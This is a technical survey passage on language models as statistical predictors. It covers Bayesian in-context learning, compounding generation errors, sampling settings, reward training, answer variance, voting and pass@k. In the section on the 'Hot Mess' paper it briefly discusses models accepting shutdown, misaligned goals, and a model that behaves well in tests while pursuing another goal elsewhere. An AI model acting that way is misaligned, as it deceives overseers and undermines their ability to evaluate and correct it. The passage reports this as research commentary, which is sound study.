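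A model can also learn whether the order of examples matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models on people's choices in psychology experiments and then shuffled the earlier trials in the prompt 50 times. Shuffling barely changed the predictions in a task with unrelated trials, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

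Order effects that look large can add little to a model's expected loss. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one ordering of the tosses and 0.8 for another. Its expected loss is only 0.036 bits above that of the Bayesian prediction, and averaging the two predictions would remove the excess. Chlon and colleagues prove that such averaging never raises the expected loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered a Qwen2.5 model's loss by just 0.002 nats. When the prompt held separate pieces of evidence for a factual question, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

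Order effects can do harm even when they increase log loss only slightly. In this example, someone who acts only when the probability exceeds 0.75 would act under one ordering but not the other.

### When attention can count

To predict like a Bayesian with a uniform prior, a network needs the numbers of heads and tails. These counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning they contain all the information the tosses give about the coin's bias. But attention weights add up to one, so attention produces averages, not totals. An attention head that weights every toss equally outputs 0.75 for both 3 heads in 4 tosses and 75 heads in 100, while the correct predicted probabilities of heads are 0.667 and 0.745.

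Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives the general condition that a summary of a prompt is sufficient for prediction only if all prompts with that summary have the same next-token distribution. Chedid also shows that attention can compute a correct posterior average of its inputs and still lose information needed for the prediction.

The network therefore has to recover the sample size. In a construction from *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026), a later part of the layer gets the number of examples from the positional encoding, the signal that makes transformers sensitive to order, and multiplies the average by that number. Feder and Urbanke instead use a head's attention to a start token. If the head attends equally to that token and to n tosses, the token receives 1/(n + 1) of the attention, so n can be recovered from the token's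 share.

Large models seem to use such counts. Chlon and colleagues could read the number of 1s and the length of the sequence almost perfectly from the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B. When they copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into the model's processing of another with different counts, the prediction moved 85% to 88% of the way to the first prompt's prediction. Copying random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

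Some problems need more than counting. For example, Feder and Urbanke built sources in which each token stands for a pair of symbols, under a code that changes with every sequence. Exact Bayesian prediction requires averaging over about 259 million possible codes. Two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. Eight-layer transformers, with more training, came within 0.003 bits of the exact prediction after 1,024 tokens.

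### Evidence that separates the explanations

In-context learning might be exact Bayesian prediction, an approximation to it, or a learned algorithm, such as regression, that does not average over sources. The table shows which observations can distinguish between these possibilities.

| Observation | Exact Bayesian | Approximate Bayesian | Other learned algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order matters for exchangeable examples | Ruled out | Possible, at a small cost in loss | Possible |
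| Predictions are less certain when the examples say little about the new case | Necessary | Expected | Absent from ordinary least squares |
| Extra loss persists on sources unlike any in training | Necessary | Expected | Absent from a method that learns every transition by counting |

The order effects show that the large models tested do not make exact Bayesian predictions for exchangeable data. Evidence on uncertainty favours approximate Bayesian prediction over ordinary least squares, whose predictions ignore uncertainty about the fitted line. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B four pairs of numbers related by a noisy straight line. Its predictions for the next number were 1.43 bits from those of least squares and 0.77 bits from the Bayesian ones, which is closer but still not very close.

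Feder and Urbanke tested small transformers on an unfamiliar source by shuffling the 64 token labels. In training, each token had stood for a pair of independent symbols under a fixed code, but after the shuffle the pairs no longer behaved independently. A method that counted which token follows which would eventually learn the new source, but a Bayesian predictor with the training prior never would, and theory put its permanent excess loss at 2.237 bits. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian predictor's excess loss was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309.

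A network can reach a Bayesian prediction by a method like gradient descent, so the gradient descent and Bayesian accounts can both be correct. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) proves that a stack of attention layers can produce such a prediction, including its uncertainty, through repeated small corrections that resemble gradient steps.

BayesBench provides evidence against a simple Bayesian account of large models. In one task, models read a user's film ratings, inferred which of four types the user belonged to, and predicted a rating for another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predicted ratings. A Bayesian would base the predicted rating on its beliefs about the user's type. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian reference, which had the full distribution of each type's ratings,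 while the models received only averages.

Feder and Urbanke caution that matching a Bayesian predictor's loss does not prove that a network computes a posterior. They also expect the match to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources. Web text may well violate that condition, and its mix of sources is unknown. Without a known prior or a restriction such as exchangeability, almost any set of predictions would be Bayesian under some prior.

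## Generating text one token at a time

Each token a language model draws becomes part of the context for later draws, so small errors in the next-token probabilities can add up over a long text. Developers also change these probabilities on purpose, through sampling settings and reward training, so the text no longer follows the distribution the base model estimated.

### From tokens to whole texts

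The chain rule turns the log ratio of two whole-text probabilities into a sum of log ratios for the tokens. Averaging over texts from the true distribution p gives the decomposition that Malagutti and colleagues prove:

$$KL(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_t E_{w_{<t}\sim p}\Big[KL\big(p(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid w_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

An average log-probability gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Since e⁵ is about 148, the model gives a typical text from p about 1/148 of its true probability.

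By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that a text has a given property, such as containing a false date, differs between p and q by at most √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats over the whole text therefore limits the difference to 10 percentage points. At 5 nats, the bound exceeds 1, so it doesn't restrict the difference at all.

The divergence doesn't give the probability of a wrong answer. If 30% of the texts from p contain a mistake, a model with zero divergence makes mistakes in 30% of its texts too. The same positive divergence can also lead to no mistakes or to many. Suppose writers choose between two synonyms with equal probability at every position, while the model chooses them with probabilities 0.57 and 0.43. The divergence is 0.01 nats per token, and no text contains a mistake. Now suppose only one token is right at each position, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99.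 The divergence is again 0.01 nats per token, but only 0.7% of 500-token texts are entirely right.

Predicting one token at a time does not itself cause errors. Shalizi points out that a predictor gets the distribution right any number of steps ahead if it gets the next-symbol distribution right and its new state depends only on its old state and the latest symbol. Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved this in 2001. A language model meets the second condition because its state is its context, which changes only by adding the latest token and, when the window is full, dropping the oldest. The difficulty is that a trained model gets the next-token distribution only approximately right.

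### The compounding-error argument

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that approximate predictions must fail on long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of T tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^T.$$

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes LeCun as saying, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." If each token has a 1% chance of error, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens. At 0.1%, it halves about every 700. Miranda (2026) observes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is sound, but that the calculation describes a real system only if the error rate is constant, errors are independent and no error can be repaired.

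Errors are unlikely to be independent, because some prompts are harder than others. Suppose half of all prompts never cause an error and the other half cause errors at 2% of tokens. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula for independent errors predicts that 0.7% of 500-token answers will be correct. The actual share is 50%, since every answer to an easy prompt is correct.

Error rates also differ between tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If each of those tokens has a 1% chance of being wrong and the rest are always right, a 500-token answer has 45 risky tokens and is correct 64% of the time. The chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially with length, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by assuming that the number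 of risky tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, or stops growing, but they have not fitted this model to data.

The essay *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the more important objection that a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance that the final answer is wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer, even though the chance of an error somewhere in the text can only rise. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the text off track and a 10% chance of bringing an off-track text back, then after 500 tokens the text is on track with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%. Miranda expects recovery to work best when a program checks each step, as a proof checker does, but reports no measurements.

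Dependence between errors can also make results worse than the formula predicts. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, a model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

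The team then edited the record of earlier turns. Accuracy at turn 100 was highest when the record contained only correct totals and fell as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the records still affected them. Sinha and colleagues suggest a link with in-context learning. A good estimate of the text distribution should behave this way, because a document full of wrong sums will probably contain more of them.

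Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in one turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. Under the same assumptions, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the length at which half of all attempts succeed from 69 steps to 693. The length of tasks that models can finish can therefore grow rapidly even if the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps.

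### What theory establishes about length

Statistical theory treats generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions from recordings. Older analyses, which counted wrong decisions, found that the learner's shortfall could grow with the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training on log loss avoids this penalty under three conditions. The model family has to contain the expert, its complexity must not grow with length (as when one set of parameters serves every step), and the total reward for a text has to lie between 0 and a fixed R. For an expert with one definite choice at each step, the expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

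$$\frac{8R\,\log(2M/\delta)}{n},$$

where M is the number of models in the family and n is the number of expert texts. With a million models, 10,000 texts, R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.015, whether the texts have 50 tokens or 5,000. If the expert's choices are random, the shortfall can shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but it still need not grow with length.

The usual d/(2n) rule suggests why. If tokens were independent, n texts of T tokens would provide nT observations, and the excess loss per token would be about d/(2nT). The total excess loss on a new text of T tokens would then be about d/(2n), which doesn't depend on T. Longer texts have more tokens to predict wrongly, but they also provide more training data for the shared parameters. In experiments on simulated walking and a video game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with length.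 They describe their results for text generation as largely similar but "more nuanced".

Language models are almost certainly misspecified, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty for length can then return. For example, suppose every prompt has one correct text and the model family has only two members. Model A is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000 but loses 1 nat per token on the other. Model B gives every correct token a probability of 0.9991.

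| | Average excess loss per token | Wrong texts at 500 tokens | Wrong texts at 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0010 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Model B | 0.0009 | 36% | 83% |

Log loss selects B, because it penalises A's large errors on rare prompts more than B's small errors everywhere.

Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole-text distributions, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all texts. They prove that any objective that adds up losses token by token can select a model whose error exceeds that of the best model in the family by a factor proportional to the text's length. A known estimator avoids this factor using the same data, but it is impractical to compute. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to removing the factor for one simple class of models.

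### Coverage

Log loss can also mispredict success when a model has many attempts at a problem and a checker picks out a correct one. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a different measure. For a number of attempts N, they define

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of texts from p to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. Lower values are better, because N attempts will probably miss such texts. KL divergence is the average of the log of this ratio, and an average can hide very different distributions.

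Suppose again that each prompt has one correct answer. One model's log loss is 5 nats on every prompt. A second model's loss is zero on 90% of prompts and 50 nats on the other 10%, so its average is also 5 nats.

| Log loss on the correct answer | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nats on every prompt | 0.7% | 97% |
| 0 on 90% of prompts, 50 on the rest | 90% | 90% |

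Which of the two models ranks higher depends on the number of attempts, and this cannot be determined from their average loss, so a guarantee based on KL divergence alone is weak. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most KL/log(N/e). If the KL divergence is 5 nats, it takes about 10²² attempts to guarantee that Cov_N is at most 0.1.

In experiments with small models trained on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The final divergence grew in proportion to text length, but coverage did not. According to the paper's main theorem, maximum likelihood can achieve good coverage even when the divergence is large, because a few prompts about which the sample contains little information can dominate the divergence. The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, coverage can suffer as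 well.

### Drift in base models

The entropy of a base model's text drifts upward as the model writes. In a well-fitted model, the average entropy of each next token in its own text should match its log loss on human text. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy rises with length in text from an older type of network and from GPT-2, an early transformer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same pattern in four model families with up to 72 billion parameters. Log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly at later positions, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Larger models drifted more slowly than smaller ones on computer code, but about as fast on Wikipedia articles and stories.

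Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. Because language has so many rare words, a model has to give some probability to each of many unlikely tokens. Eventually it draws one, and the new context resembles little in its training data. In their simplified version, a text derails when the model draws a token that occurred only once in training, so the rate of derailment depends on the same singleton share as the Good–Turing estimate. If a token's frequency is proportional to its rank to the power −α, with α above 1, this share shrinks as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the size of the training sample.

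For code, the measured α is about 1.5, so a tenfold reduction takes 1,000 times as much data. With α = 1.1, close to the figure for stories, it takes 10¹¹ times as much. These predictions roughly match the measured trends, but a comparison of three datasets is only modest support.

### Temperature and truncation

Developers usually limit drift by making unlikely tokens less likely. With a temperature of T, generation raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one:

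$$q_T(w)=\frac{q(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v q(v)^{1/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which are then rescaled to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal.

Applying a temperature T to each token generally gives a different distribution from applying it to whole texts. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, or B with probability 0.4, always followed by the same ending. Applying T = 0.5 to the first token raises the probability of A to 0.69. Applying it to the 11 complete texts, ten with probability 0.06 and one with probability 0.4, lowers the total probability of the texts that start with A to 0.18.

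In principle, a suitable whole-text temperature can make entropy match log loss without raising the loss, but it requires a sum over all possible texts. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure can do the same by penalising tokens, such as A, that lead to uncertain continuations. They call the procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every position. In their experiments, ordinary temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 lowered entropy but raised log loss on human text.

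Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. Truncation can be understood as undoing smoothing, which protects a model from enormous losses on rare tokens but makes generated text worse. If smoothing puts 0.2% of the probability on tokens that don't belong at each step, about 63% of 500-token texts will contain at least one such token.

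Truncation is a crude correction because it can also remove genuine words that are rare. In the earlier counting example, add-one smoothing gave "cat", "dog" and "fox" probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 removes "fox" and raises the other two to 2/3 and 1/3, although "fox" has a true probability of 0.1. This brings back the zero probability and infinite log loss that smoothing was meant to prevent.

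### Reward training as reweighting

Reward training changes the probabilities of whole answers. If p₀ is the starting distribution, which for simplicity can be the base model's, developers look for the distribution q that maximises

$$E_q[r(y)]-\beta\,KL(q\,\|\,p_0),$$

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀. Let

$$q^*(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

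Substituting p₀ = Zq\*e^(−r/β) turns the objective into β log Z − β KL(q‖q\*). Only the second term depends on q, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when q equals q\*. The ideal solution is therefore q\*, the starting distribution p₀ multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood.

The table compares this with temperature and truncation for three one-token answers. The last column uses β = 0.5.

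| Answer | Base model | T = 0.5 | Top-p at 0.9 | Reward | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 0.21 |

B stays three times as likely as C because they earn the same reward. An answer with zero probability in p₀ stays at zero, but a very unlikely one can become the most likely. If its starting probability is one in a million and its reward is 1 higher than every other answer's, its new probability is 2% with β = 0.1 and 99.8% with β = 0.05. Actual training only approximates this solution.

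Developers cannot sum over every text to compute the penalty, so they estimate it from generated samples. The simplest method averages the log ratio of the two models' probabilities over the sampled texts. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) instead adds up the exact divergences between the models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text, as in the chain rule. Both estimates are unbiased, and the second never has a larger variance than the first.

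### Loss of diversity

The penalty does little to preserve variety. If a model keeps only answers that made up a share s of the starting distribution's probability, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, its divergence from that distribution is −log s. Keeping 1% therefore gives a divergence of 4.6 nats over the whole text, regardless of its length. With β = 0.1, a gain of 0.46 in average reward offsets the resulting penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with that much more reward than another wins only 61% of comparisons.

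In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured output diversity in the base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each of four tasks, they generated 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 4 means as much uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

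| Model and task | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 1.23 | 1.16 | −6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 4.96 | 1.27 | −74% |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentence completion | 9.49 | 1.71 | −82% |
| Gemma-3-12B, stories | 8.68 | 2.16 | −75% |

The branching factor fell in all 12 combinations of model and task, in most cases by more than 60%. The total entropy of an answer did not always fall. For stories, it fell by 64% for Llama but rose by 29% for Gemma and 2% for Qwen, because post-trained models often wrote longer stories and each extra token added some uncertainty.

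These comparisons do not isolate reward training, since post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. Part of the drop may occur because post-trained models follow the task better, as base models often treated a request for a story as a short passage to continue. Cao and colleagues also found that post-training lowered entropy and raised log loss on human text, and that the largest post-trained models had too little entropy.

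Answers can differ in meaning even when entropy per token is low. Cheng, Tian and Xu found that, at a given average entropy and length, post-trained models' answers varied less in meaning than base models' answers. However, extra entropy was associated with a much larger increase in this variety in the post-trained models, which suggests that more of their remaining randomness affects content rather than only wording.

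### Outputs that still estimate the text distribution

Texts sampled from a base model at temperature 1 without truncation follow the model's estimate of the text distribution, including its tendency to drift. The model's next-token probabilities remain estimates of that distribution under any sampling settings, as long as the software reports the probabilities before applying the settings.

Anyone who knows the temperature can undo its effect on the probabilities. At T = 0.5, taking square roots of the adjusted probabilities and rescaling them recovers the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Truncation preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, but the probabilities of the other tokens are lost.

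After supervised fine-tuning, a model's probabilities estimate the distribution of answers developers chose, but reward training leaves them no longer estimating any distribution of written text. Dividing them by e^(r/β) and rescaling would recover the starting distribution only if the reward function were known and training had reached the ideal solution. A researcher studying how people write therefore needs the base model, though a user who wants the single best answer may do better with the reward-trained model.

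## Bias and variance across repeated answers

A language model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same question because it samples tokens at random. The errors in those answers have a systematic part, which all the answers share, and a random part, which varies from one answer to the next. Voting over many answers reduces only the random part.

### One fixed model, many answers

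The classical bias-variance decomposition averages over models refitted with new data or a new seed. Here the model is fixed, and the average is over repeated samples of its output and, in some experiments, over different worked examples in its prompt. Answer bias is the error of the model's average answer, and answer variance is the spread of its answers around that average.

The same error can be training variance for a developer who could train the model again and answer bias for a user who has only one trained model. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 50, and two training runs that differ only in their seed produce models whose answers average 44 and 56. Each model's answers have a standard deviation of 3. Across the two runs, the training bias is zero and the training variance is 36. But a user who has only one of the models faces a squared answer bias of 36 and an answer variance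 of 9.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply the log-loss decomposition for separately trained models to multiple-choice questions, using repeated answers in place of training runs. Let f be the probabilities that one answer gives to the options, and f̄ their rescaled geometric mean over many answers. The bias term, which plays the role of squared bias, is the log loss of f̄ on the correct option. The variance is the average of KL(f̄‖f). They add up to the error, the average log loss of a single answer. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always gives the same answer to a question, and 1 if its average answer is always right.

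Consider a question with options A to D, where A is correct. One model always gives B a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. A second model is just as confident each time, but it favours A, B, C and D equally often.

| Model | Error (nats) | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours B | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 | 0% |
| Favours each option equally often | 3.46 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 60% |

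The second model still has some bias, because its average gives A a probability of only 1/4.

Error-incoherence depends heavily on how extreme the probabilities are. With 0.7 and 0.1 in place of 0.97 and 0.01, the second model's error-incoherence is 24%. If each answer names only one option, the other options get zero probability and the log loss can be infinite, so Hägele and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to every probability before rescaling. The second model's error-incoherence is then 93%, and it would be 87% with 10⁻⁶. A version based on squared error needs no such constant and gives 50%. They found similar trends with each version, so the trends are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

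### Reasoning length and model size

The team collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge, they prompted the models with ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers for each set. On SWE-bench, where models repair real software, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed and measured how far it was from passing them all. They also asked questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being switched off. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

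In every setting, the variance share was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning or more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the team also split the answers to each question at their median length. On GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer half had a clearly higher variance share, although accuracy was similar in both halves.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the correlation between longer reasoning and less consistent errors may come from the questions rather than the models. A long chain of reasoning can justify more of the answer options than a short one, which may justify only one or two. Larger reasoning budgets, which users can set, slightly reduced the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not always make errors less consistent.

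Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, and grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As size increased, bias fell at a similar rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on hard ones. As a result, variance's share of the error fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy.

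The result was clearer in a synthetic experiment, where the team trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each transformer then continued from its own earlier steps. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

Averaging answers reduced the variance share of the error. With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging the probabilities from E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of its single-answer value and left the bias unchanged. If a single answer has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.3, variance makes up 60% of the total. Averaging 32 answers reduces that share to about 4% without changing the model or the questions.

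### Predicting how future systems will fail

Hägele and colleagues infer that when very capable systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will more often look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) disputes both this inference and the evidence on model size. RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, the variance share stayed level or fell as models grew. In another model family, Gemma 3, it fell on four of five groups of questions.

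Error-incoherence is also a ratio, the variance divided by the sum of squared bias and variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.001 and variance falls from 0.2 to 0.01, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 91%, although the variance is 20 times smaller. A broken model that always gives the same answer has an error-incoherence of zero because its answers have no variance.

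Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the relation with size is complex but the relation with task length is extremely robust. He expects measured trends in bias and variance to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In another reply, the team conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team then revised its blog post.

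Another difficulty with the inference is that bias exists only relative to a target. A multiple-choice question has a correct option and a unit test has a required result, but an open-ended question about a model's aims may have no target, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the answers to those questions varied. Where a target exists, developers may have trained the model towards a slightly different one. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of bias could come to dominate as capable models get better at what they were trained to do. Their experiments could not test this because the team chose tasks on which it believed the training goal and the intended goal agreed.

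The measurement would also miss a model that answers correctly during tests and pursues another goal elsewhere, since its test answers would show no bias. Variation is not always a fault. One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to play at random. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that the variance share combines failures with different causes and remedies.

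The study gives good evidence that these models' errors are less consistent on questions that take longer to answer. It gives weak evidence about the goals of future systems, because none of its experiments included a capable model with a wrong goal.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to return the most common one. With two options and an odd number n of independent answers, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

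$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If n answers are independent and each is correct with probability p, the probability that more than half are correct approaches 1 as n grows if p is above one half, and 0 if p is below it. This result is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century.

| Chance that one answer is right | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 75% | 98% |
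| 40% on every question | 25% | 2% |
| 90% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 54% | 50% |

In the last row, single answers are right 60% of the time on average, yet voting lowers overall accuracy because it raises accuracy only slightly on the questions the model usually gets right and lowers it a lot on the others.

Repeated answers from one model to the same question are close to independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compared five sessions in which the same model answered the same questions, and found that its success rate on each question barely changed. Voting therefore removes answer variance about as well as theory predicts. More votes make the result more likely to be the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

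With more than two options, the right answer needs only to be more common than any other to win a vote. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a model with 1 billion parameters to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Single answers were right about 27% of the time. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but voting got 45% right because the wrong answers often differed from one another. Voting accuracy levelled off after about 64 answers. At least one of the 256 answers was right on 88% of problems.

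Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models each answer the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, 64 times per question. Voting reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. This is possible because voting can lower accuracy by at most 10 points on a question the model gets right 10% of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one the model gets right 40% of the time, if the wrong answers are scattered.

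Both models discussed above were small and did not reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their weights. For both models and on all five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on competition mathematics, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. This makes wrong answers harder to outvote. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on the mathematics problems voting removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

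Althoubi's result can be consistent with the finding that longer reasoning goes with a higher variance share, because the two studies measure different things. Althoubi compares only wrong answers with one another, whereas error-incoherence also depends on how often the model is right. If a model gives the right option half the time and the same wrong option the other half, its wrong answers always match, but its error-incoherence is still about 95% under the formula with 10⁻¹².

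### Success in k attempts

If someone can recognise a right answer, it need not be the most common one. It only has to appear. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, researchers generate n attempts, with n at least k, and count the c that are right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the estimator

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no right answer. Each group consists of k independent attempts, so the probability that it contains no right answer is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt is right. The fraction is an average over all groups, so its expected value is also (1 − p)ᵏ, which makes the estimator unbiased.

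If 2 of 10 attempts are right and k is 5, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁵ gives only 67%. This simpler method gives results that are too low on average because the curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

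Researchers should apply the estimator to each question and then average the results, rather than apply it to the average success rate. In an example from Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters solved mathematics problems 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right answer 96% of the time. The measured success rates on individual problems imply 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

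### Selecting an answer with a checker

A user who receives one answer benefits from extra attempts only if something picks out a right one. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability φ, and the system returns an accepted answer at random. Each attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + φ(1 − p). Iyengar shows that after N attempts the system returns a right answer with probability

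$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The table uses a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Right answer returned, 10 attempts | Right answer returned, 100 attempts | Right answer among 100 attempts |
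|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 67% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 15% | 63% |

The same checker is much less useful on the harder question, where most of the answers it accepts are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts rechecked accepted answers, which were more likely to be wrong the more attempts the model had needed. A sound proof checker has φ = 0, so a/s is 1 and extra attempts keep helping as long as the model has some chance of finding a proof.

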